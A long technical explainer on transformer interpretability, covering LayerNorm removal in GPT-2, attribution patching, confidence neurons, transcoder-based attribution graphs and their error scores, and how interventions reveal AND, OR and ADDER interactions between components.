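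The 0% error follows from the algebra, because with a constant divisor the two terms of DE(c) subtract to give exactly the attribution. The measurement mainly confirms that the researchers removed the division correctly. The 49% error is more informative because it applies to an unmodified model that interpretability researchers have studied heavily. The researchers found no consistent proportion between error and effect, so a fixed factor cannot correct the attributions. But the 49% is for single logits, and many analyses use the difference between two tokens' logits. The error may be smaller there, because a change of scale shifts each logit in proportion to its size, and part of this shift cancels in the difference.

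The test covers only the final LayerNorm. A direct effect excludes everything that reaches the output through later heads and MLP layers, so it doesn't involve the other 24 LayerNorms in GPT-2 small. Attributions in the LayerNorm-free model are exact for the last step, but effects through later layers still depend on softmax and activation functions.

### Attribution patching did not improve

Activation patching measures these indirect effects as well. The experimenter runs the model on a corrupted prompt, such as one with the names changed, swaps in one activation recorded on the clean prompt, and measures the change in the output. Each activation needs its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the swaps together from a single gradient, using two forward passes and one backward pass:

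effect of the swap ≈ ∇f · (a_clean − a_corrupted)

Attribution patching gives a first-order estimate, which would be exact if the output depended linearly on the activation. Interpretability researchers expected LayerNorm to cause much of the error, because its gradient is zero along the direction of the residual stream itself.

Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching estimates with true activation patching on 480 prompts in which the model must complete a sentence with the right name. They patched the whole residual stream before each block of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching is known to work badly. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over token positions and compared the model without LayerNorm to the control. The average improvement was −0.026, so the estimates were slightly worse without LayerNorm, but the difference is small next to the standard deviation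 of 0.082 across layers.

Baroni and colleagues infer that other nonlinearities, such as softmax and the MLP layers, must be the main source of error. This fits with softmax saturation, which can make a gradient badly underestimate a change in attention. The experiment shows that making LayerNorm linear is not enough to make gradient estimates reliable, but it covers only one task in the smallest GPT-2 and does not show how much each nonlinearity contributes. It also does not rule out that LayerNorm causes error in the original model, because the two fine-tuned models may differ elsewhere and errors from several sources can partly cancel.

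### Confidence neurons stop working

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes neurons in the last MLP layer that need LayerNorm to work. Such a neuron writes a large vector in directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero, so it adds almost nothing to any logit. But the vector increases the norm of the residual stream, so the final LayerNorm divides by a larger σ and all the logits shrink by about the same factor. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. Halving both logits gives 0.73 and 0.27, which keeps the ranking but makes the model less confident. Stolfo and colleagues found these neurons in GPT-2 and also in LLaMA2 7B, a larger model that uses RMSNorm.

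Direct logit attribution gives these neurons almost no credit, because it freezes the scale through which they act.

Baroni and colleagues identified the same three top confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium, its control and its LayerNorm-free version, and replaced each neuron's activation with its average over 1,000 sequences. In the original model, replacing all three lowered the entropy of the output (a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability) by more than 3%, while the loss changed by only 0.1%. In the model without LayerNorm, neither the entropy nor the loss changed. The neurons still had their characteristic weights but no longer had any way to affect the output.

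The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the expected calibration error, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. Both comparisons are with the original model, so fine-tuning may explain some of the change. In GPT-2 XL, entropy was 2.396 in the original, 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.358 in the fine-tuned control, so fine-tuning alone increased confidence more than fine-tuning with removal did. XL's calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025. Confidence neurons also matter less in XL, where the top three had about a tenth of the effect they had in GPT-2 small, and in the opposite direction.

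Losing these neurons does not fully explain the higher loss after LayerNorm is removed. When the researchers disabled the top three in the GPT-2 small control, its entropy matched that of the LayerNorm-free model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06. They suggest that layers throughout the network may now have to process inputs that vary more in size.

### The final LayerNorm has a separate role

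Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, explain why the last LayerNorm is harder to remove than the others. With it in place, training cannot lower the loss by making the final vector longer, because LayerNorm's division cancels any change in length. Without it, once the correct token has the highest logit, scaling up all the logits lowers the loss. For example, if the correct token has a logit of 4 and its only rival has a logit of 2, the loss is 0.13. Doubling both logits reduces it to 0.02, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. The vectors therefore tend to keep growing during training.

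The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues penalizes differences in scale between positions, but it allows all the scales to grow together. Kanavalau and colleagues instead penalize departures from a fixed target scale, measured early in the run. They also remove the LayerNorms differently, by replacing each one with a mixture of the normal LayerNorm and a fixed rescaling. A single weight, shared by all the layers, gradually shifts the mixture from LayerNorm to the rescaling.

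With this method, GPT-2 XL without any LayerNorm had a loss of 2.65 on the unfiltered Pile instead of 130, so removing LayerNorm does not inevitably cause extreme losses. On filtered text, removal also raised the loss of the three smaller models less than it did with Baroni and colleagues' procedure. GPT-2 small had a loss of 2.842, compared with 2.876 for their version and 2.811 for the control. Some of the increase they measured was therefore due to their procedure rather than to the absence of LayerNorm.

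Kanavalau and colleagues got their most stable results by keeping the final LayerNorm and removing all the others. But the final LayerNorm is the one that makes direct logit attribution inexact, so attributions in these models are still approximate.

### Evidence from newer architectures

Unlike GPT-2 (2019), most current open models use RMSNorm, gated MLPs and rotary position encodings, which build position into the queries and keys. Kanavalau and colleagues trained models with these three features from scratch on simple synthetic stories, tapering off the normalization during training. Removing all but the final RMSNorm raised the loss by 0.7% to 1.5%. The largest of these models had 30 million parameters, and the researchers caution that the method may not work with billions of parameters or with the extreme activations found in modern models. Baroni and colleagues began adapting their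 method to Pythia, another family of open models, but ran out of time.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 LayerNorms from a model of GPT-2 small's size in which piecewise-linear functions had already replaced two smooth ones: sparsemax for softmax and LeakyReLU for GeLU. Removing the LayerNorms raised the loss on OpenWebText by 0.0087, while the two earlier substitutions had raised it by 0.063. Somani wanted to prove properties of a circuit formally. Without the final LayerNorm, the logits are a linear function of the final vector, so one can calculate exactly how large a disturbance to that vector must be to change which of two tokens has the higher logit.

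Other designs may depend more on normalization. Looped transformers send the residual stream through the same block repeatedly. *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) finds that LayerNorm makes this block less sensitive as the activations grow, which keeps the loop stable near the points where it settles. A constant divisor would not adjust in this way.

Some models also normalize a block's output before adding it to the residual stream. For these models, *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) recommends including the gain of this extra RMSNorm when attributing logits to heads, then checking that the parts add up to between 90% and 110% of the true total. A lower limit alone would miss attributions that are too large.

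Researchers can also replace normalization before training begins. The models in *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) use a scaled tanh function in place of LayerNorm and match or outperform normalized models. Tanh is still nonlinear, but it acts on each entry of the vector separately, so two components interact only in entries that both write to.

### A removable nuisance or a working part?

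Baroni and colleagues first concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". They retitled the ICLR version *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* and claimed only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance in these models.

A GPT-2 model can learn to work without LayerNorm with little increase in average loss on ordinary text, but the original models do use it. It limits the logits on strange inputs, and confidence neurons in the smaller models act through it. Average loss on ordinary text barely reflects either function, because such text lacks strange inputs and the neurons affect confidence far more than loss. LayerNorm is probably a nuisance in most analyses of which token a model ranks highest, but it is part of the mechanism in analyses of the model's confidence or its behaviour on unusual text.

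It is less clear what we can learn about the original model from a retrained one. Heimersheim took the success of removal as evidence that freezing LayerNorm probably does not hide important behaviour, but stressed that the original model fails completely if its LayerNorms are linearized without fine-tuning. Neither result shows whether the usual kind of freezing is safe, because researchers normally freeze σ separately for each prompt, whereas removal imposes one constant on all prompts. Confidence neurons are a clear case in which freezing the final scale does hide some of the model's behaviour.

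Retraining also changes a model's internals. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's vector normally grows in length from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer. In the retrained model without LayerNorm, it stays between about 300 and 500 throughout. The share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention falls from 55% to 45%. The vector's growth also disappeared in runs without the auxiliary loss, which penalizes unequal scales, so that loss is not the only cause.

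Much else changes little when LayerNorm is removed. The same confidence neurons can be identified from their weights in every version, and attribution patching gives very similar results in the original, the control and the model without LayerNorm. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) similarly reports that small models trained on arithmetic tasks with and without RMSNorm showed the same qualitative differences between architectures, though the differences were smaller with RMSNorm.

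A circuit found in a LayerNorm-free GPT-2 is a reasonable hypothesis about the original model. Researchers can test it by making the same interventions in the original. Somani calls the verified object a "calibrated artifact" and does not claim to prove anything about the unmodified model.

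## What the error terms in attribution graphs measure

Retraining permanently removes a nonlinearity from a model and changes the model in the process. An attribution graph instead leaves the model unchanged and holds its nonlinearities fixed for a single prompt. The graph represents the model's output on that prompt as the result of additive effects between interpretable features. It also contains error nodes, which hold the part of the computation that the features fail to reproduce. These nodes measure only part of the graph's total error.

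### Transcoders and replacement models

The path expansion stops at an MLP layer because the activation functions turn many contributions into one number. Ameisen and colleagues therefore put a different network in the MLP's place. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, the description of an open-source library for building attribution graphs, write it as

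z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, ŷ is the predicted output, and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. A feature reads from the residual stream along its encoder vector (a row of W_enc) and writes along its decoder vector (a column of W_dec). The function f sets most activations to zero. Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU, which passes a number through unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero.

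A transcoder is still nonlinear, but its nonlinearity is easier to study because only about a hundred features are active at each token, and many of them each respond to one recognizable concept, whereas a neuron often responds to several unrelated ones. For this, a transcoder often has at least 32 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the stream at one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP output and for every later one. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is then a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier layers:

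ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ' ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ'→ℓ} a^{ℓ'}

where a^{ℓ'} holds the activations of the features that read at layer ℓ'. All layers train together, on the squared prediction error plus a penalty that keeps activations sparse. The largest versions had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The replacement model runs attention and LayerNorm as usual but replaces each MLP output with the transcoder features' prediction. An error in one layer changes the input to the next, so the features soon receive inputs unlike those in training. The best replacement for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues limited the test to tokens that the original predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, to leave out easy cases. The figure therefore doesn't apply to ordinary text as a whole or to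 Haiku.

An attribution graph for one prompt requires a closer match to the original model than the replacement model gives, so it is built from a local replacement model. The local model uses the same features as the replacement model, but takes its attention patterns and LayerNorm scales from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and position, it also adds an error term, the true MLP output minus the predicted one. Every activation and logit then equals the original model's.

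The corrections guarantee this match however poor the transcoder is. Even if the transcoder always predicted zero, the match would hold because the corrections would contain the entire MLP output. The evidence of the transcoder's quality is how much of the output depends on the corrections.

### Edges are sums over paths

Once the patterns and scales are fixed, everything between one feature's decoder and a later feature's encoder is linear. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

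A_{s→t} = a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the source's activation and w_{s→t} is the change in the target's input per unit of that activation. For a feature that writes to one layer only, with decoder vector d_s, and a target with encoder vector e_t, the weight is

w_{s→t} = d_sᵀ J e_t

The matrix J describes how information travels from the source feature to the target feature through the residual stream and the attention heads. A cross-layer feature contributes one term for each layer it writes to before the target, and the edge is the sum of these terms.

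Ameisen and colleagues write J as a sum over paths that take one step per layer. Each step either stays in the residual stream, which multiplies by the identity, or goes through a head, which multiplies by the head's attention weight and its OV matrix. A path's contribution is the product of its steps. This is the path expansion of an attention-only model, except that it runs from a decoder to an encoder instead of from the embedding to the unembedding. For features three layers apart in a model with 12 heads per layer, the sum has 13³ = 2,197 terms, counting each chain of heads once.

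A single backward pass from the target feature, with gradients blocked at the MLP outputs, attention patterns and LayerNorm scales, gives the summed weight of the paths from every possible source, so the paths don't have to be listed individually. Paths through an MLP are not included in the Jacobian J and appear in the graph as chains of edges through feature nodes.

Suppose a source feature with activation 2 is at the same position as its target. The residual path contributes 0.5 to the weight between them. One attention head between them attends to its own position with weight 0.2, and its OV matrix maps the source's decoder vector to a vector whose dot product with the target's encoder vector is 1, so the head contributes another 0.2. The total weight is 0.7, and multiplying it by the source's activation gives an edge of 1.4. If the target also receives 0.5 from a token embedding and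 −0.3 from an error node, its input is 1.6. This is above the target's threshold of 1, so its activation is also 1.6.

In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) build such graphs for a model that also processes images, and they call this sum a "complete additive explanation" of how earlier representations influence later ones. It is complete for the run that supplied the frozen values. If we delete the source feature, the target's input falls to 0.2, which is below the threshold, so its activation falls to 0 rather than 0.2. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) also note that the edge values are exact given the model's attention patterns and LayerNorm scales, and ignore whatever the features contributed to them.

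The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the attribution graph for this prompt, edges run from features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote each word's first letter in its position in the acronym, and from those to features that promote "DAG". The edges from words to letters go through attention heads, which carry the information to the end of the prompt.

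### Error nodes

Besides features, tokens and logits, the graph has an error node for each layer and position. Yang and colleagues define its content as

e(x) = MLP(x) − TC(x)

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction. An error node has edges to later features and logits, which follow the same formula as other edges except that no activation multiplies the vector. It has no incoming edges, because the correction is a recorded vector that nothing in the graph computes. Ameisen and colleagues write that these nodes "pop out of nowhere".

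This matters most when the errors are large. In one example, someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware but scrambles the spelling and capitalization, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes. The graph shows active refusal features at the end, but it's impossible to trace where they came from. The transcoder was trained on very different text, so its poor predictions here are unsurprising. The problem is not limited to strange prompts. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in an August 2025 post by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode, report that in many cases there are too many error nodes for them to trace the important circuits.

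Attribution graphs also omit the error's dependence on earlier features. In the original model, e(x) is a function of the MLP's input, so it would change if an earlier feature changed. The local replacement model fixes e(x) at its value on one prompt, so the error node has no incoming edges, even if two earlier features together caused the whole error.

### The replacement score and the completeness score

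Ameisen and colleagues measure the share of a graph that depends on errors with two scores. Both start from the same table. They take the absolute value of every edge, or alternatively set negative edges to zero, and divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that the shares sum to one. Call the resulting matrix N. An entry of N² adds up the routes of two edges between a pair of nodes, each weighted by the product of its shares, and N³ does the same for three edges. The total influence of one node on another is an entry of

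B = N + N² + N³ + … = (Id − N)⁻¹ − Id

Every path to a logit starts at a token or an error node. The replacement score is the fraction of the total influence on the logits that starts at tokens and passes through features. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's inputs that come from features or tokens rather than errors, averaged over all nodes with weights given by their influence on the logits.

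Take a graph with one output and one feature. The output draws 0.7 from the feature and 0.3 from an error node. The feature draws 0.6 from tokens and 0.4 from another error node. Three routes lead to the output:

| Route | Strength |
|---|---|
| Tokens → feature → output | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| Error → feature → output | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
| Error → output | 0.30 |

The replacement score is 0.42. The completeness score averages the non-error shares of the output (0.7, with weight 1) and the feature (0.6, with weight 0.7), which gives (0.7 + 0.7 × 0.6)/1.7 = 0.66.

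Completeness is more lenient than replacement because it gives partial credit. The feature explains 70% of the output, and completeness includes all of that 70% even though errors supply part of the feature's input. Replacement includes only paths that contain no error, so it shrinks with every step. In a chain where every node gets 0.8 of its input from the previous node and 0.2 from an error, completeness is 0.8 at any length, while replacement is 0.64 for two steps and 0.33 for five.

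Both scores can understate an error's importance because they ignore signs and so count influence that cancels. Suppose a feature receives +5 and −4.9 from two other features and +0.9 from an error node. The absolute values sum to 10.8, so the error's share is about 8%, even though it supplies 0.9 of the net input of 1.0.

Pruning adds a second kind of error. A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the most influential nodes and edges. When they score a pruned graph, the deleted nodes count as errors. Pruning the graph of one acronym prompt at different thresholds gave:

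| Pruning threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

A low score for a pruned graph may therefore reflect a weak transcoder or a researcher's wish for a small diagram.

### What the published numbers cover

The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. These percentages measure the distance between predicted and true MLP outputs when the transcoder reads the original model's activations. They don't determine the replacement model's 50% match, which also reflects errors that build up from layer to layer.

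Ameisen and colleagues report scores for individual graphs of one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". The published graph, which is pruned, scores 0.61 on replacement and 0.80 on completeness. With per-layer transcoders, whose features each write to only one layer, the same prompt scores 0.37 and 0.78.

The two kinds of transcoder have almost equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores, and the number of steps probably explains much of the difference. On another prompt, an analogy between countries and their capitals, the average path from tokens to logits had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Two steps with a non-error share of 0.80 at each step give a replacement score of 0.64, and four steps with a share of 0.78 give 0.37. So the cross-layer transcoder's higher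 replacement score may come more from shorter paths than from smaller errors at each step.

Shorter routes are easier to read, but they may leave out steps that the model takes. In the per-layer graph for the capitals prompt, one route passes through seven consecutive nodes that represent "Copenhagen". The cross-layer graph collapses them into features of the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues connect such repetition to LayerNorm. In many models the residual vector grows longer from layer to layer, so dividing by its scale shrinks what earlier layers wrote, and later layers have to write the same information again to keep it readable. A cross-layer feature can do all this rewriting itself. But in this example "Copenhagen" features also activated a "Denmark" feature, and the two groups then reinforced each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction. If the original model works that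 way, the simpler graph misrepresents the mechanism, and its higher replacement score does not reflect the error.

Open replications have since reached high scores on small models. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026), which presents a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. One GPT-2 graph, for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is', has a replacement score of 0.77. The transcoders explain 70% to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, less than the best transcoder for the 18-layer model. The scores can't be used to rank the transcoders because the models and prompts differ, but they show that a graph can score well even when its transcoder misses a fifth or more of the variance.

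The replacement score can also fall sharply after a small change to the model. *Circuit-Diff* (Friedman and Song, 2026) edited single facts in the weights of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. It built graphs of the edited model with a cross-layer transcoder trained on the unedited one. Across 20 trials, the median replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score moved much on prompts about related facts that the edit had not changed. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, the replacement score after the edit was 0.49. Training the transcoder further on the edited model's activations, using general text, did not restore the score.

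Friedman and Song take the gap between the two drops to mean that error nodes absorb what the transcoder can no longer model. The scores fit this reading if the damage is concentrated in a few places. Suppose that each node in a chain of ten steps draws 0.95 of its input from non-error nodes. Replacement is then 0.60 and completeness 0.95. If the share falls to 0.45 at only the step nearest the tokens, replacement drops to 0.28 and completeness to 0.91. The experiment shows clearly that error nodes respond when the MLPs produce outputs that the transcoder never learned, because the difference goes into the errors. The result does not suggest that the edited model is less additive than before.

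### Reconstruction, scores and slopes come apart

Better reconstruction does not reliably give a better graph. Lindsey and colleagues added a linear connection from each GPT-2 transcoder's input to its output. This lowered the reconstruction error at the same sparsity, but replacement scores did not improve and were lower in most settings. They suggest that the extra connections pass on errors from earlier layers. They also trained the transcoders further to make the whole replacement model's predictions resemble the original's. This improved the predictions but not the replacement scores.

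*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) found the reverse with sparse autoencoders, using unpruned graphs from 300 conversations. One variant reconstructed single tokens slightly worse than another (a normalized error of 0.167 against 0.162) but had higher replacement and completeness scores, for reasons that are still unclear.

The edge formula suggests one reason why reconstruction error and the scores can diverge. Reconstruction error depends on the full length of the error vector, while the scores depend only on the parts that influential features and logits read. A large error in directions that no feature or logit reads leaves both scores at 1, but a small error along the encoder of a crucial feature lowers them sharply.

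A transcoder can also predict an output correctly and still respond wrongly to changes in its input, just as freezing one factor of u² at u = 5 gives the right value but half the slope. The slopes of an MLP layer form its Jacobian, a matrix of how much each output entry changes per unit change in each input entry. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measures the cosine similarity between the Jacobians of Gemma 3 4B's MLP layers and those of per-layer transcoders of the same layers. The similarity was about 0.3, where 1 would mean that the slopes agree up to an overall factor.

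Most of that agreement came from a minority of features. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both closely match those of a single MLP neuron. These features alone reached the same 0.3, while all the others together reached about 0.05. This affects every chain of edges in a graph, because a path through a feature uses the transcoder's slope, not the MLP's. The comparison covers only very small changes, and most of the evidence comes from per-layer transcoders, though early checks on two cross-layer ones suggest a similar problem.

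Features can also divide up a computation differently from the model, and the difference need not appear as error. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* studies how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The features revealed much of the structure, but the replication also hints that sparse replacement networks may divide up the mechanism in their own way. Lindsey and colleagues describe some of these features as surprisingly narrow, such as one that is active only when the starting year ends in a number near 11. They add that a transcoder's training preserves information but not geometry. Other researchers have evidence that transformers represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, whereas attribution graphs of addition show lookup tables for particular combinations of digits.

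### How a graph without error can miss every interaction

Using the MLP's own neurons as features gives the clearest case of a perfect score. An MLP layer's output is exactly a sum over its neurons, so a graph that includes all of them leaves nothing for the error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the replacement score reached 1.0 when they kept every neuron. When they kept only the 10 to 100 strongest neurons per token, the graphs scored below those built from one public family of transcoders. The full set of neurons is hard to interpret despite its perfect score. Using neurons as features does not change the model, so its components still interact through the same softmax, LayerNorm and activation functions.

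An error node in an attribution graph is the difference between an MLP's true output and the transcoders' reconstruction of it. Attention has no transcoder, and the local replacement model copies the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales from the original run. These values are therefore exact on that prompt and need no error nodes.

Error terms can miss a large effect, as in the earlier example of a head that attends to two positions. One component raises the attention weight on the first position from 0.50 to 0.88, and another raises the value there from 1 to 3, so the output is 2.64. With the weight frozen at 0.88, the graph attributes 0.88 of this output to the original value and the other 1.76 to the component that raised it. No MLP is involved, so there is no error, and both scores are 1. The component that raised the attention weight has no edge, even though the output without it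 would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is 1.14 lower. The 1.76 edge also includes 0.76 that comes from the interaction between the two components.

In the acronym graph, the word "National" has little influence on "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by shaping the attention patterns, whose formation the graph leaves out. On other prompts, the main thing to explain is why the model attends where it does. Kamath and colleagues try to fill this gap with a method for expanding attention scores.

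Error terms also leave out a component's effect on the LayerNorm scale. In the earlier two-dimensional example, removing the component that writes (0, 4) changes the normalized value of the first coordinate, but the graph has no edge from that component to anything that reads only that coordinate. Dividing by the recorded scale reproduces the original normalized value exactly, so the missing effect adds no error.

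The local replacement model preserves part of the interaction that activation functions create between inputs, because its features still have thresholds. These are its only nonlinearities. The neuron in the earlier example has a bias of −1, receives 0.8 from each of two heads, and outputs 0.6. A transcoder feature with the same weights and bias would reproduce it without error. If we deleted one head and ran the local replacement model again, the feature would correctly output 0. But the graph's edges show only 0.8 from each head, so a reader could not tell from them that neither head has any effect without the other.

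Some features exist only because such conjunctions are necessary. Suppose a feature should detect that two numbers sum to 5, so it should be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3. Before the threshold, its input is a sum of one term for each number, so the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must add up to the same amount as those for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 are both above the threshold, at least one of the other two must be too, and the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that no feature can compute a general sum in one step. The models they studied use intermediate features, for example one that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The interaction between the two digits then has its own node, which is an improvement over the bare path expansion, although the edges into that node are still simply summed.

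Attribution graphs can also omit features that matter because they stay below their thresholds. By default, the graph includes only active features, and an inactive feature that the transcoder correctly leaves at zero adds no error. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar people or questions suppress them. Michael Jordan's familiar name switches those features off, which helps explain why the model answers a question about him, but the graph for that prompt does not include them. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", where they were active. For unsupervised searches, they suggest deleting active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that switch on.

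## Changing components one at a time and together

An attribution graph describes a single run of the model, but researchers also use it to predict the effects of changing components. If one feature has a strong edge to another, switching off the first should weaken the second. Researchers test such predictions by intervening in the original model. Changing one component at a time shows whether the graph predicts that component's effect correctly, but to learn whether effects add, researchers have to change components both separately and together.

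### Perturbation tests of the local replacement model

A cross-layer feature is awkward to remove because it writes to many layers. In the original model, what it writes to layer 2 may help cause the output of layer 3, so subtracting its contribution at both layers could count one effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which computes the altered MLP outputs once, holds them fixed over a chosen range of layers, and lets the original model run normally after that range. However, the fixed outputs partly or wholly overwrite any knock-on effects inside the range.

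They used this method to remove every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared three ways of predicting how much each removal would change the output probabilities. The best predictor was the feature's total influence on the logits, which adds up the unsigned strengths of all routes through the graph. The feature's direct edges came second, and the size of its activation came third. The multi-step routes in a graph therefore carry information about the original model.

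They then compared each feature's influence on later features with how much those features' activations changed after the removal. The Spearman correlation, averaged over the 20 prompts, was 0.72. This correlation compares only how the pairs rank, so a graph that overstated every effect tenfold would score as well as an accurate one. Both quantities are absolute values, so an edge with the wrong sign would not lower the correlation either.

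Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention patterns in the original model too, at their values from the unchanged run. A feature that acts only by changing attention patterns, as in induction, has no edge in the graph and no effect in this experiment. The graph and the experiment would therefore match, even though the feature matters in the unmodified model.

Direct edges are also nearly certain to pass. An edge measures how a target feature's encoder reads the source's decoder vectors through fixed linear maps, and the experiment changes those vectors while keeping the encoder and maps the same. Ameisen and colleagues write that these edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed", and that confirmation is guaranteed when the intervention ends at the target's own layer. If feature A excites B and B excites C, inhibiting A will weaken B almost automatically, so the informative test is whether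 C and the output change as well.

A broader test compares the whole local replacement model with the original. Ameisen and colleagues changed the residual stream at one token position by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random direction, or altering an earlier feature. They ran both models with and without the change and compared the resulting differences at each layer. One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. For the 18-layer model, the cosines ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8 across layers and types of change.

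A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. Even with the best possible length, an estimate at that angle has a normalized error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If the two averages described a single typical case, nearly all of the 0.4 error would come from the estimate's direction. The estimate's length would be either right or about 40% too small, since both give the same error at this angle.

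Further downstream, the direction of the response becomes less accurate gradually, but errors in its magnitude can become what Ameisen and colleagues call catastrophic, especially with larger transcoders. They suspect that the frozen LayerNorm scales are the cause. To see how this could happen, suppose that the stream has length 10, and that every layer reads the normalized stream and writes a vector of length 2 in the same direction. If the stream is then lengthened to 15, normalization in the original model cancels the change, so each layer still writes 2 and the difference between the two runs stays at 5. The frozen model divides 15 by the recorded 10, so the first layer writes 3 instead of 2. The same happens at every later layer, so after ten layers the difference still has the correct direction, but its length is 15, three times too large.

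This explanation fits the pattern of errors but is unconfirmed. The transcoders' own errors also build up from layer to layer, and removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 small did not make attribution patching more accurate. Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders gave similar directions. The per-layer transcoders had lower normalized error one layer after the change, but in the largest versions their error then grew slightly faster.

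The interventions in the case studies are coarser. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a group of similar features at once, pick the layer range with the largest effect, and check whether other groups change in the expected direction. They often have to set features to negative multiples of their activations, because setting them to zero changes too little. In the acronym example, reversing the sign of the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the output, while multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect.

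Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final digit 6 in "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model confidently answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. Both results still support the graph's separate paths for the final digit and the approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level, with much room for improvement.

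### AND, OR and ADDER gates

If two components back each other up, removing either one alone may change nothing. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this case an OR gate, one of three ways several sender components can act on a receiver. In an OR gate, any one sender is enough to produce the effect. An AND gate requires all of them, and in an ADDER gate each sender contributes its own share.

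Researchers can test a sender from two directions. Denoising is the activation patching described earlier, which restores a sender's normal activation in a run on a corrupted prompt. Noising does the reverse and puts the activation from the corrupted prompt into a normal run. With two senders that are each worth 0 or 1, the gates give these results:

| Gate | Output with both | Output with one | Output with neither | Loss from noising one | Gain from denoising one | Interaction |
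|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the four-term interaction formula, which always equals the noising loss minus the denoising gain. Let a be one sender's contribution and b everything else that differs between the two prompts. Noising the sender reduces the output by f(x + a + b) − f(x + b), and denoising it increases the output by f(x + a) − f(x). The difference between these two amounts is the interaction term. This holds for any function f, not only for logic gates. Comparing the noising and denoising results for one component therefore measures how much it interacts with the rest of the model.

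Chen and colleagues derive that noising and denoising both recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates. Most methods of circuit discovery use noising. If such a method removes edges one by one, it can delete one branch of an OR gate without changing the output, after which the other branch becomes essential and stays. The order of the search determines which branch stays, and this helps explain why repeated searches can return different circuits. Gradient estimates of noising find neither branch, because a small change to either one doesn't affect the output. Chen and colleagues checked these conclusions on a one-layer toy transformer built to contain all three gates.

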